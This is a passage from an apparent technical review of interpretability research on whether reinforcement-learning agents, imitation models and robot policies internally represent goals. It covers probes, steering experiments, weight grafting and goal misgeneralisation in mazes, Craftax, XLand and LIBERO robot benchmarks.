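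Newer versions of the maze would make the experiment easier. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, the cheese is in the top-left corner by default and in a random place with probability α. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a simplified version and varies α to see how it affects the policies agents learn. Its agents receive the walls, the mouse and the cheese as separate inputs, so a simple observation baseline would be easy to build. Researchers could train networks with different values of α and check whether the probe's predictions followed the change from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese.

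A brief search in early December 2026 found no probe of this kind for the maze network. Even if one passed these tests, it might only be predicting which set of pushes would be larger. To show that the network had selected a goal, a researcher would have to change the decoded variable from "corner" to "cheese" without changing the cheese-tracking channels. The agent should then go to the cheese wherever it was, including in the far corners where editing channel 55 usually failed.

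## Game agents with several targets: Heist, Craftax and XLand

The maze network had only one object to seek. Agents in richer games pursue several targets in turn, so a probe must distinguish between them within a single run. In Heist and Craftax, however, the reward function never changes. The current target depends on the agent's progress, so a probe for it identifies the agent's current step towards a fixed goal, not which goal it has. In XLand, the objective differs between episodes, but the agent receives it as an input.

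### Heist: three keys and a gem

Heist belongs to Procgen, the collection of games that also includes CoinRun and the cheese maze. The player has to reach a gem, the only source of reward, in a maze where coloured locks block the way. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each key opens the lock of its own colour, and the keys the player holds appear in the top right corner of the screen. *EnvGen* (2024) explains that the locks are nested, so the player can't open the green lock before the blue one.

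A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in 2026, examined a network that had mastered Heist after about 800 million training steps. The network is convolutional, like the one in the cheese maze, but smaller. In a level with all three locks, it has to collect the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem, in that order. Other levels have fewer locks or none.

The order persists even when it serves no purpose. In a cross-shaped test maze with no locks and one of the four objects in each arm, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, even though it could have walked straight to the gem.

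Langosco and colleagues had found a similar habit in Keys and Chests, a game they adapted from Heist. Each chest costs one key to open, and only chests earn a reward. They trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who use their own version of the game, point out that most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests distinguish an agent that wants only chests from one that also values keys, while most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly do.

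The cross maze is another episode that distinguishes between two explanations of an agent's behavior. The Heist agent might value keys for their own sake, or it might just be following the order its training levels required.

### Reading the current target, layer by layer

The thesis trained linear probes on each of seven layers to predict which of the four objects was the agent's current target and which direction the agent should move.

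| Layer | Direction | Current target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First convolutional (conv1a) | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| First fully connected (fc1) | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The researchers see two stages here. The middle layers identify the target, and the later ones convert it into a movement.

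The top and bottom rows probably reflect the probes more than the network. In conv1a, a probe on the whole layer did no better than guessing, yet five single channels each detected the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, and others did the same for the red key and the gem. A linear probe on the whole layer can use all of those channels, so its failure looks like a training problem. The last row is odd too, since information about direction should not vanish in the final layers, which determine the network's move.

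The high scores in the middle have a simpler explanation than a stored target. Because the order is fixed, the picture shows the target. A rule can assign the blue key a value of 3, the green key 2, the red key 1 and the gem 0.5, counting only objects the agent has not yet collected. The highest value then marks the current target at every stage of a normal level. This rule is linear, so a linear probe could reach 100% even if the layer recorded only which keys remain.

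The summary of the thesis doesn't report an observation baseline, which would be the obvious check. A linear probe on raw pixels might do badly, because the locks have the same colours as the keys and a collected key reappears in the corner of the screen. A fairer baseline would be a probe on three yes-or-no inputs for which keys are left. If it matched the network probe's 99.3%, as it should, the network probe's result would be evidence that the network can detect keys.

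The lock-free maze is a harder test. All four objects are present at the start, so the scoring rule always gives "blue", but in about 7% of runs the agent did something else first. A probe that predicted those exceptions would be detecting more than which keys remain.

### Shared channels at different levels

The cheese maze network had a group of channels that tracked one object. To test whether the Heist network had a separate group for each key, the researchers built a T-shaped maze with a single object at the end of one arm. They recorded the network's activations as the agent walked towards the object. At every step, they also swapped in each of the other three objects and recorded the activations again, so the maze and the agent's position were identical across the four recordings.

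The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. Channels' average activity over the walk had a correlation of 0.956 between one object and another in conv3a, and 0.931 in conv4a. The four curves rose and fell together, one above the other. The researchers conclude that the network encodes the target by how strongly shared channels activate, without reserving channels for particular objects.

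They trained sparse autoencoders on both layers to check whether the mixture contained separate codes. The autoencoders' features showed the same pattern, with one feature responding at different levels to different objects.

In the T-shaped maze, though, the object is the only thing to see or pursue. The level of activity could therefore depend on the object's colour, whether or not the network treats the object as a target.

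Over full episodes, strongly negative activations in conv4a covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the activations around that key jumped to nearly zero. One channel's average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the objects disappeared. So a channel's average activation partly measures how much of the maze is left to do. This correlates with the current target, since fewer objects remain later in the game, but it is closer to a progress marker than to a code for "green key".

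### Steering with a constant

If activation levels matter, shifting them might change the agent's target. To test this, the researchers returned to the cross maze and added the same constant to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Constant added | What the agent collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Blue key first, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
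| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

In conv1a, the best constant sent the agent to the gem 50% of the time. The agent mostly kept navigating competently, but it more often collected nothing when the constant was large.

This is striking because a constant carries no information about where anything is. When Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 in the cheese maze, they marked a location, and the agent went there. Here the network apparently had to locate the green key without being given its position.

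A bias towards one direction could also explain the 94%. The researchers varied the position of each object within its arm, but they mention shuffling objects between arms only for a later experiment. If the green key was always in the same arm, a constant that made the agent favour that direction would have produced the same result. This is a real concern because the cheese maze network had channels that pushed it up or right. Repeating the test with the objects in random arms would settle whether a directional bias explains the result.

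The researchers propose that raising the activations imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. If so, larger constants should lead to the red key and then the gem. A positive constant did lead to the red key in conv2a, but in conv4a a negative one did, and the gem never rose above about 3% there. The researchers say they are unsure why negative values lead to the red key, and that it is hard to predict which constant will produce which target. They also warn that the constant may work through a different pathway from the one the network normally uses to select a target.

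### Clamping acts on places

In a second, more local intervention, the researchers set the activations to zero in the regions covering three of the four arms. The maze did not change, and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the untouched arm in 100% of the tests.

When the objects were moved between arms, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whichever objects were in them. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it away every time, and leaving out one of them reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

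The edit made the agent ignore a place, so it acts on locations and not on object identity. If it had erased the network's code for "blue key", the agent should have ignored the blue key wherever it was. Activity in a region is also near zero after the agent has collected the object there, so the simplest reading is that clamping makes the network treat an arm of the maze as finished. Clamping would then change the network's information about the state of the maze, which leaves open how the network ranks the remaining targets.

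Clamping only the blue key's arm would test whether the agent's usual ranking of the keys is produced there. If the agent still went for the green key before the red one, wherever the two were, the ranking would have to be produced elsewhere.

Clamping is still the better evidence of how the network works, because zero lies within the normal range of its activations. In another experiment, setting single channels to different values at one location attracted the agent to different objects, but most of the successful values were far outside the normal range. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one network. The pattern of negative regions appeared in other versions, but the roles of individual channels drifted during training.

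### Craftax: good probes and an equally good baseline

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and it earns rewards for completing increasingly complex achievements. Many achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, a research post, examined a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for 1 billion steps on Craftax. Unlike the Heist network, this agent uses a record of past observations, so it could remember what it was in the middle of doing. The researchers chose Craftax because its tasks share skills such as navigation and combat. They hoped this would encourage a general reasoning ability that they could direct toward different goals.

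They trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square in view that it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were linear probes on the raw observation, which lists the surroundings and the agent's inventory. They also tried to switch the agent to another target by adding the directions the probes had learned to its activations as steering vectors, but the agent did not pursue the new targets.

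They conclude that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what the observation provides, and that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The baseline supports the first conclusion, at least for information that a linear probe can find, but the second goes further than the evidence. Suppose the agent has wood, stands beside a crafting table and has no pickaxe. A probe on the observation can predict that a pickaxe comes next. The probe scores would be the same whether the agent held "make a pickaxe" as an explicit goal or simply reacted to the table, because the observation already provides almost all the information needed for the prediction.

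Episodes in which the observation doesn't determine the agent's target would be more revealing. For example, the agent might have the same surroundings and inventory at two moments but go for coal after one and a cow after the other. Some of these differences would be due to chance. If a probe could predict the rest, the agent's internal states would contain something carried over from its past.

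The failed steering is also inconclusive. If the probe for "pickaxe next" relies on information about the wood and the table, adding its direction to the activations might distort the network's representation of its surroundings without changing any goal.

The same kind of baseline gave the opposite result for the Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The paper's probes predicted future moves and box pushes separately for each square of the board, and they did far better on the agent's activations than on the observation. The researchers could also steer the agent by altering the decoded plans inside the network.

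Differences between the games explain much of the contrast between the Sokoban and Craftax results. The smaller Sokoban probes read the activations for just one square, and the matching baseline received only the contents of that square. Whether a box will cross an empty square depends on the whole puzzle, so the baseline had little information to predict it from, while the network had already computed a route. In Craftax, the next step is often obvious from the observation. The Sokoban probes also read the agent's plan, not which goal it has, since its task is always to push the boxes onto the targets.

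### Grafting weights into the Craftax agent

After the probes failed, the Craftax researchers studied the agent's weights instead. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, giving each copy a different reward and penalising large changes to the weights. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most changed ones into the original agent. Then they measured how much of the new reward this agent earned over 1,000 episodes.

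They tried 12 rewards:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or on lava

Grafting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy.

When the researchers repeated the retraining for the same reward with five random seeds, the sets of most-changed weights overlapped substantially. By chance, two sets of 25,000 weights would share about 125, and five sets would share practically none. The sets for different rewards also overlapped when the tasks were similar, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. When the researchers grafted the weights for two rewards at once and averaged any shared weights, the agent mostly pursued both.

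The researchers interpret this as evidence of partly retargetable "reflexes". They think the agent has learned many associations, such as approaching coal when coal is near, and the graft strengthens some of them. They found no sign of a general planner with a slot for the goal. Each set of weights belonged to a particular task from the agent's training, so the method offers no obvious way to give the agent an arbitrary new goal. They describe the evidence as inconclusive on whether the weights evaluate actions against goals.

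Torches are harder for the reflex view to explain, since the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table. A chain of reflexes could still produce them, because each step leaves its product in the inventory, where it can trigger the next. To test for planning, one could put the only cow out of sight, behind an obstacle that requires a tool, and see whether the grafted agent makes the tool first.

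The experiment has other limits. The grafted values came from new training, so they show how small a change can redirect the agent, but not where the original agent kept its objective. The penalty on large changes also favoured small edits. The overlap between zombies and skeletons could reflect better fighting as much as a preference for a target.

The main limit of the grafting result for probing the current objective is that weights stay fixed within an episode. A grafted agent is effectively a different agent with a different constant objective. The weights can encode a constant objective without the activations representing it as a variable, so the grafting result is compatible with the failed probes.

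A cleaner test of grafting would use an agent whose two objectives differ only in the reward. One small project has produced such agents in a 4 × 4 grid with coloured keys. Training alternated between phases that gave a high reward for the purple key and phases that did so for the blue key. The rooms came from the same distribution throughout, and nothing in the agent's input indicated which colour was being rewarded. By the end of most phases, the average return on the current objective was between 0.9 and 0.95, out of a maximum close to 1. The difference between a "purple" and a "blue" version of the network must therefore lie in its weights. The project's author had not yet looked for this difference, but hoped to edit the network so that it would fetch a colour it had never been trained to fetch. Success would be evidence of the general slot that the Craftax researchers did not find.

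### XLand: whether the goal is satisfied

XLand-MiniGrid takes its name from XLand, an older three-dimensional environment. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents on a huge variety of XLand games in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives the goal as an input at every step, but never the reward. One part of the network, without access to the goal, processes what the agent sees, another encodes the goal, and a third combines the two.

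Stooke and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes and arranged the activations from each part on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. They then checked whether certain properties were concentrated in particular regions of the map. They counted a property as represented if a state's position on the map predicted it with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy when the property is present and when it is absent.

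Being in a rewarding state passed this test. Since the agent doesn't receive its reward, it must have compared what it saw with its goal. It had some direct help, because the network had an extra output trained on correct answers to predict whether the current goal's conditions held.

This reading shows whether the agent's goal is satisfied, not which goal the agent has. An agent near a purple sphere and an agent holding a yellow cube may both be in a rewarding state, under different goals. Even a perfect probe for "my goal is satisfied" would give a positive result in both cases, so it could not distinguish the goals.

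Some details of the game, such as the number of alternative ways to satisfy the goal, showed up clearly in the part of the network that encodes the goal, but finding them there is close to reading the input. The same details did not pass the test after the network had combined the goal with its observations. A miss on this map is weaker evidence that the details are absent than a failed probe would be, because the map was fitted without labels and keeps only the broad pattern of the activations.

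Stooke and colleagues also changed the goal during an episode, which had never happened in training. Across 500 simple tasks, the agent did almost as well after the change as an agent whose memory they wiped when the goal changed. So the agent follows whichever goal it currently receives. But the experiment changed the agent's input, not its activations, so it doesn't show which activations carry the goal through the later layers.

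## A model that infers the subgoals of the agents it imitates

A network can also learn about goals without reward, by predicting what goal-directed agents will do next. In December 2025, researchers at Google reported training sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence as language models do, on recordings of expert agents visiting coloured cells in a set order. The recordings included observations and actions, but no rewards or labels for where the expert was heading. The team then looked for the expert's current subgoal in the models' activations and tried to control the models' behaviour.

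### Eight colours in four pairs

In the simpler environment, the expert takes shortest routes around a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. Stepping on a coloured cell out of order ends the episode. The colours, numbered 0 to 7, always come in the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, and each pair is one subgoal. A training task joins three pairs, so the expert might have to visit 0, 1, 4, 5, 2 and 3. The coloured cells, the walls and the expert start in random places in each episode, so no subgoal corresponds to a fixed place on the grid. At each step the model receives the current position of everything on the grid, but no list of the cells already visited.

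The 16 training tasks follow a pattern. After each pair, only two of the others ever come next. The team's test task joins six pairs and uses none of the transitions from training:

| Pair just completed | Next pair in training | Next pair in the test task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | 4–5 or 6–7 | 2–3 |
| 2–3 | 0–1 or 6–7 | 4–5 |
| 4–5 | 0–1 or 2–3 | 6–7 |
| 6–7 | 2–3 or 4–5 | 0–1 |

In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot walks between four coloured areas, and the model has to predict the forces at its eight joints. Each colour is a separate subgoal, and the training tasks leave out transitions in the same way. The robot's demonstrators completed only about 80% of the training tasks. The team used a transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the robot.

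### Inferring a goal from movement

In the earlier formula for an ideal agent's belief, the agent's actions dropped out, because it chose them without access to the hidden goal. An expert does know its goal, so its actions are evidence. Someone watching the expert head for a subgoal g should believe

P(g | history) ∝ P(g) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where π is the expert's goal-conditioned policy.

Suppose the expert is heading for either a blue cell three squares straight up or a red cell three squares up and three to the right, and picks at random among the moves that shorten its route. Its first move is always up if its goal is blue, but only half the time if its goal is red. One step up raises an observer's probability for blue from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 4/5. If the first moves were the same for both goals, even a perfect observer would be unsure of the goal until the moves differed.

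### What the probes found

The team trained linear probes at each depth of the six-layer transformer to predict the current subgoal. Accuracy was about 30% on the input to the first layer, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four pairs. It jumped to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Accuracy also rose within an episode as the model saw more of the expert's behaviour. Probes near the output did worse once the transformer had trained for more than about 100,000 steps.

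The first layer's input describes only the current observation, so the 30% is an observation baseline. It is a weak one because a linear probe on that input can't combine the expert's position with the blue cell's to detect that they are adjacent. Some of the rise to 50% may therefore come from the network computing which cell is nearby, without using memory.

The rest could come from a very simple memory. Imagine an observer who knows the training tasks but remembers only the last coloured cell the expert touched. Before the first cell, this observer has to guess among four pairs. After the first cell of any pair, the current pair is certain. After the second, two pairs could come next. If all six legs of a task are equally long, the observer's average accuracy is

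(25% + 100% + 50% + 100% + 50% + 100%) / 6 ≈ 71%.

That is well above the probes' 50%, assuming that figure averages over whole episodes. The observer's accuracy would also rise during an episode, from 62.5% during the first pair to 75% during the other two. So neither the probes' accuracy nor its rise during an episode is evidence that the network infers a subgoal from the direction of movement.

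Past positions are the model's only evidence about the subgoal, so a good probe has to depend on them. A better test would measure how much the network has inferred from them. It would use only the steps before the expert reaches its first coloured cell, when there is no previous one to remember, and compare the probe's output with the ideal belief. An untrained transformer would again be a useful control.

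The random layouts don't separate the subgoal from the physics, because a given move always had the same effect.

### A controller for each subgoal

The interventions give stronger evidence. The team froze the trained model and gave each subgoal its own controller, a matrix U that changes a layer's activations from e to e + Ue at every step. On the grid, U had rank 16, so it could respond to only 16 combinations of the layer's 256 activations and change them along only 16 directions. To train the controllers, the team activated the one for the expert's true subgoal and adjusted its U so that the model predicted the expert's actions better.

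The constant that steered the Heist agent was the same whatever the agent saw. Here the change Ue depends on the current activations, so a single matrix can have different effects when blue is on the left and when it is on the right. When the team activated the controllers in the right order, the model could complete sequences longer than those in training that combined the subgoals in new ways. Sampling actions from the model without controllers had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing such a sequence.

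The team trained the controllers on the correct labels, so the controllers' success does not prove that they act on the same variable that the probes read. Probing the layers after the controller would help settle this. If the "blue" controller worked by changing the model's subgoal, a probe trained on ordinary recordings should read "blue" in those layers even when the earlier moves pointed to red.

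The team also trained a "metacontroller" to find the subgoals without labels. It chooses a code that determines the matrix U and decides when to change that code. During training it has access to the whole recording, including later steps, because the expert's first few steps often fit several goals. It learned to change codes almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals. When the team trained the underlying model alongside the metacontroller instead of keeping that model frozen, the metacontroller usually kept its first code throughout, so the result depended on what the frozen model had already learned.

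Codes from one layout also had some effect in others. In the robot environment, switching to a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a transition between colours that never occurred in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. Most runs still failed, which the team attributes partly to noise in how it obtained the codes. But in some successful runs the robot turned back from another colour, which the demonstrators rarely did, so the code did more than strengthen the movement already under way.

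### Readable late, controllable in the middle

Subgoals were readable from the middle of the network to its last layer, but the controllers worked best in the middle. Longer training made subgoals harder to read near the output but generally made the controllers in the middle more successful on new sequences.

A likely reason is that the network still has to turn a subgoal such as "go to blue" into a move. A controller in the middle can leave that to the remaining layers, which can already route around walls. Near the output, the next move is mostly determined, so a linear change would have to produce a different move by itself. The subgoal is also of little use in the last layer once the move is chosen, which would explain why the probes got worse there.

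Language models show a similar gap. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. They compared the layer where a probe best recognised the emotion with the layer where adding an emotion's direction most changed the text that the model wrote:

| Model | Best layer for probing, as a share of depth | Best layer for steering |
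| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 74% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-o | 29% | 54% |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding "joy" at the last layer had no more effect than adding a random direction. The paper's headline 26-fold difference compares that single layer with four earlier layers steered together. A fairer comparison, with one earlier layer, gives about a seven-fold difference. The emotion's name became a likely next word only a few layers after the best steering layer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best once the representation is stable but before the model has selected a word. That fits the imitation model, but not MiniCPM-o, where the best probing layer came first. Steering several layers of MiniCPM-o towards joy had no clear effect, though, so its best steering layer may be weak evidence.

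A change can also fade on its way to the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a language model with the weights of a linear probe, at a layer where such probes worked well. The effect disappeared within a few layers, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers instead made the effect last to the output. In the imitation model, too, later layers could recompute the original subgoal from the expert's past positions. The controllers may avoid this because they act at every step, which changes the record of earlier steps that those layers receive.

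Choosing the right layer may not be enough, because even within a layer, the best direction for reading the goal can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose one activation equals the goal, coded as +1 or −1, plus noise n, and a second equals n alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the goal exactly, so the best probe uses both. But on average, only the first activation differs between the two goals. Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second, which doesn't depend on the goal.

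Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two classes, Σ describes how the activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-activation example, a small λ gives the subtraction and a large λ gives the first activation alone. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

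The failed attempt to steer the Craftax agent along the probes' directions may therefore have used the wrong direction, the wrong layer or both.

### Whose subgoal it is

While the imitation model processes a recording, any internal representation of the subgoal is an inference about the expert, and the model isn't pursuing anything itself. But when the model generates its own actions, each action it samples becomes part of the history, and the model then processes it as if the expert had chosen it.

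Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a small example to show why this is a problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model that has learned to predict this expert can correctly infer from the choice of box 1 that the prize is there. If the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. But it then takes its own choice as evidence and predicts the prize with certainty, when the true chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action a as an intervention, written do(a), which tells it nothing about the hidden fact θ:

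P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

It can still learn from what happens after the action.

In the example with the blue and red cells, an ideal imitator with no information about the goal moves up with probability 3/4. If it moves up and treats that step as the expert's, the probability it assigns to blue being the goal rises to 2/3, and the probability that it moves up again rises to 5/6. A random first step can therefore lead to a consistent walk to blue. The Google team found that its model, when generating actions itself, reproduced sequences from the training data, as one would expect if it inferred subgoals from its own actions and then followed them.

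Whether the resulting belief is a delusion depends on the task. If the environment rewards only a visit to red, the model has become confident of the wrong goal, as with the frog. If nobody has set a task, there is no expert whose goal the model could get wrong, and "blue" only describes where the model is going.

The same code could therefore encode a belief about someone else in one run and select the model's own target in another, and a probe would output "blue" both times. To test whether the model reuses the code, researchers could train a probe on the expert's recordings and apply it to runs that the model generates itself. If the model does reuse it, the decoded subgoal should predict which cell the model visits next, and replacing that subgoal partway through a run should send the model to a different cell.

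## Robot policies that encode the requested object and reach for another

The imitation model in the previous section had to infer where an expert was heading. Many robot policies also learn by imitation, but they receive the goal in words, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". In 2026, several groups studied policies whose activations still contain the word "milk" while the arm reaches for the ketchup.

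These vision-language-action policies usually start from a model trained on pictures and text. It turns the camera images and the instruction into tokens, each standing for a patch of an image or a piece of a word. An operation called attention lets the activations at one token draw on those at others. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the results to produce movement commands. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two examples. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 3 billion parameters for pictures and text and 300 million for actions. Its action expert starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a short series of movements. GR00T N1.7, from Nvidia, works similarly.

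### A new request in a familiar scene

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested whether the instruction determines which object such a policy picks up. They used LIBERO-Object, a simulated benchmark with ten scenes, each with its own target object in training. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. Besides π0.5 and GR00T, they tested FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video. They repeated the test with two of the policies on a real robot, in six scenes.

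| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed task with it | Went for original object | Completed task with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
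| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots were competent, since they usually put an object in the basket. It was just the wrong object.

The instruction still had some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and GR00T's fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. When they replaced only the nouns with random ones, success stayed at 96.6% and 94.4%. So in these scenes, success seems to depend more on the sentence looking like an instruction than on it naming the right object. Wulff and Cangelosi similarly found that, on longer LIBERO tasks, the movements π0.5 and GR00T predicted changed a lot when the instruction was empty but relatively little when it named an absent object.

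### What the probes could read

Jiang and colleagues then trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T. They paired each of the ten simulated scenes with six instructions, one for each object in it, for 60 cases. They did the same with six real scenes of six objects each, adding 36 more. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the instruction's tokens and trained one linear probe to predict the requested object and another to predict the scene. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out cases.

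This was to be expected for the requested object. The instructions were identical except for the object's name, so the observation baseline, a probe on the text itself, would score 100%. The probes on the network read the tokens where that name came in, and they did equally well before the researchers fine-tuned the policies on these tasks. The control tasks from the worked example wouldn't help here, because the problem is which tokens the probe reads, not how much it can memorise. The result shows that the network keeps the word at these tokens, but it is little evidence of whether anything downstream uses it.

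The scene result is more informative because each simulated object appears in six scenes, so the text doesn't reveal the scene. Visual information must therefore have reached the instruction's tokens. The probe's task was still easy, because all six cases from a scene shared the same picture.

Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5's activations were organised. On a two-dimensional map, cases with the same object lay close together before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the middle layers grouped cases by scene, although the first layer still grouped them by object and the last did so to some extent. Jiang and colleagues also split the activations into 12 components and measured the share of each component's variation that only the scene could explain and the share that only the object could. From the second layer on, fine-tuning raised the scene's share and lowered the object's in all 12.

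More scene information at these tokens fits a policy that relies on the scene, but it isn't a sign of failure in itself. A policy that followed its instructions would also have to combine the object's name with the picture to find the object.

The attention results are also hard to interpret. By one measure, the instruction's tokens supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of π0.5's input to action generation on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T, the figures were 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO and 13.5% on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues consider these contributions weak, but the measure counts only direct input from the instruction's tokens to the action expert. An image token's contribution counts as visual even if that token already carries information from the instruction.

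They also show a case in which the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce. They don't claim that any of these patterns causes the failure.

### The scene as a proxy for the instruction

In the LIBERO-Object demonstrations, following the instruction and doing what the scene usually calls for lead to the same movements. The second is close to a proxy goal, and a new request in a familiar scene is a distinguishing episode. CoinRun was similar in that the coin was always at the end of the level. In LIBERO-Object, however, the target varies between episodes, which gives a probe something to decode, although the target never varies independently of the scene.

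"Goal" may be too strong a word for what these policies learn. A network that maps a familiar picture to a familiar movement would behave the same way without representing any goal.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how far the scene alone can take a policy. They trained one version of a policy with instructions and another without, then tested both on 24 household tasks from a benchmark called RoboCasa. The version that had never received an instruction succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the other. They repeated the comparison on the four parts of LIBERO:

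| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO-Goal is the exception because the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks. The 9.8% is about what a policy would score by guessing among the ten tasks.

Both Lian and colleagues and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, explain the shortcut with information theory. Let v be the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H measures uncertainty, for example in bits. The amount that the instruction adds to the picture for predicting the action is

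I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The lowest possible loss in imitation training is H(a | v, ℓ) when the policy uses both the picture v and the instruction ℓ, and H(a | v) when it uses only the picture. Xu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the instruction raises this minimum by at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the picture.

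If each scene always goes with one instruction, ignoring the instruction adds no loss. If a scene goes with one target in 95% of its demonstrations and another in the other 5%, ignoring the instruction adds at most 0.29 bits. With six equally common targets, it would add at most 2.58 bits. So even a few demonstrations with a different target create some pressure to use the instruction, much as a few levels with a randomly placed coin did in CoinRun.

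The argument shows that a policy loses little by taking the shortcut, but it doesn't show that a policy with access to instructions will take it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested this by removing the instruction from policies that had trained with one. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96.0% of the time, but π0.5 fell from 91.0% to 31.6% and SmolVLA from 89.2% to zero. Some of the drop may have occurred because an empty instruction is unfamiliar input and disrupts the policy. Even so, not all of these policies had learned the picture-only rule, although the picture would have been enough.

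The same network can also depend on the instruction in one scene and ignore a change to it in another. Jiang and colleagues used versions of each policy trained on all four parts of LIBERO. On LIBERO-Goal, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. This would be expected if a policy learns to use the instruction when the image alone doesn't determine the task.

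### Replaying the activity of another task

Grant and colleagues also recorded each policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. When they overwrote two layers of π0.5's action expert at every step, the arm's movements matched the recorded task rather than the requested one 99.6% of the time, over 1,968 episodes. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

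The effect also appeared when π0.5 ran on a physical arm. The arm performed the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the intervention, and a random change of the same size to the activations caused it in only 1 of 48 trials. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the old coordinates in all 50 trials with the recorded activations, and to the object's new position without them.

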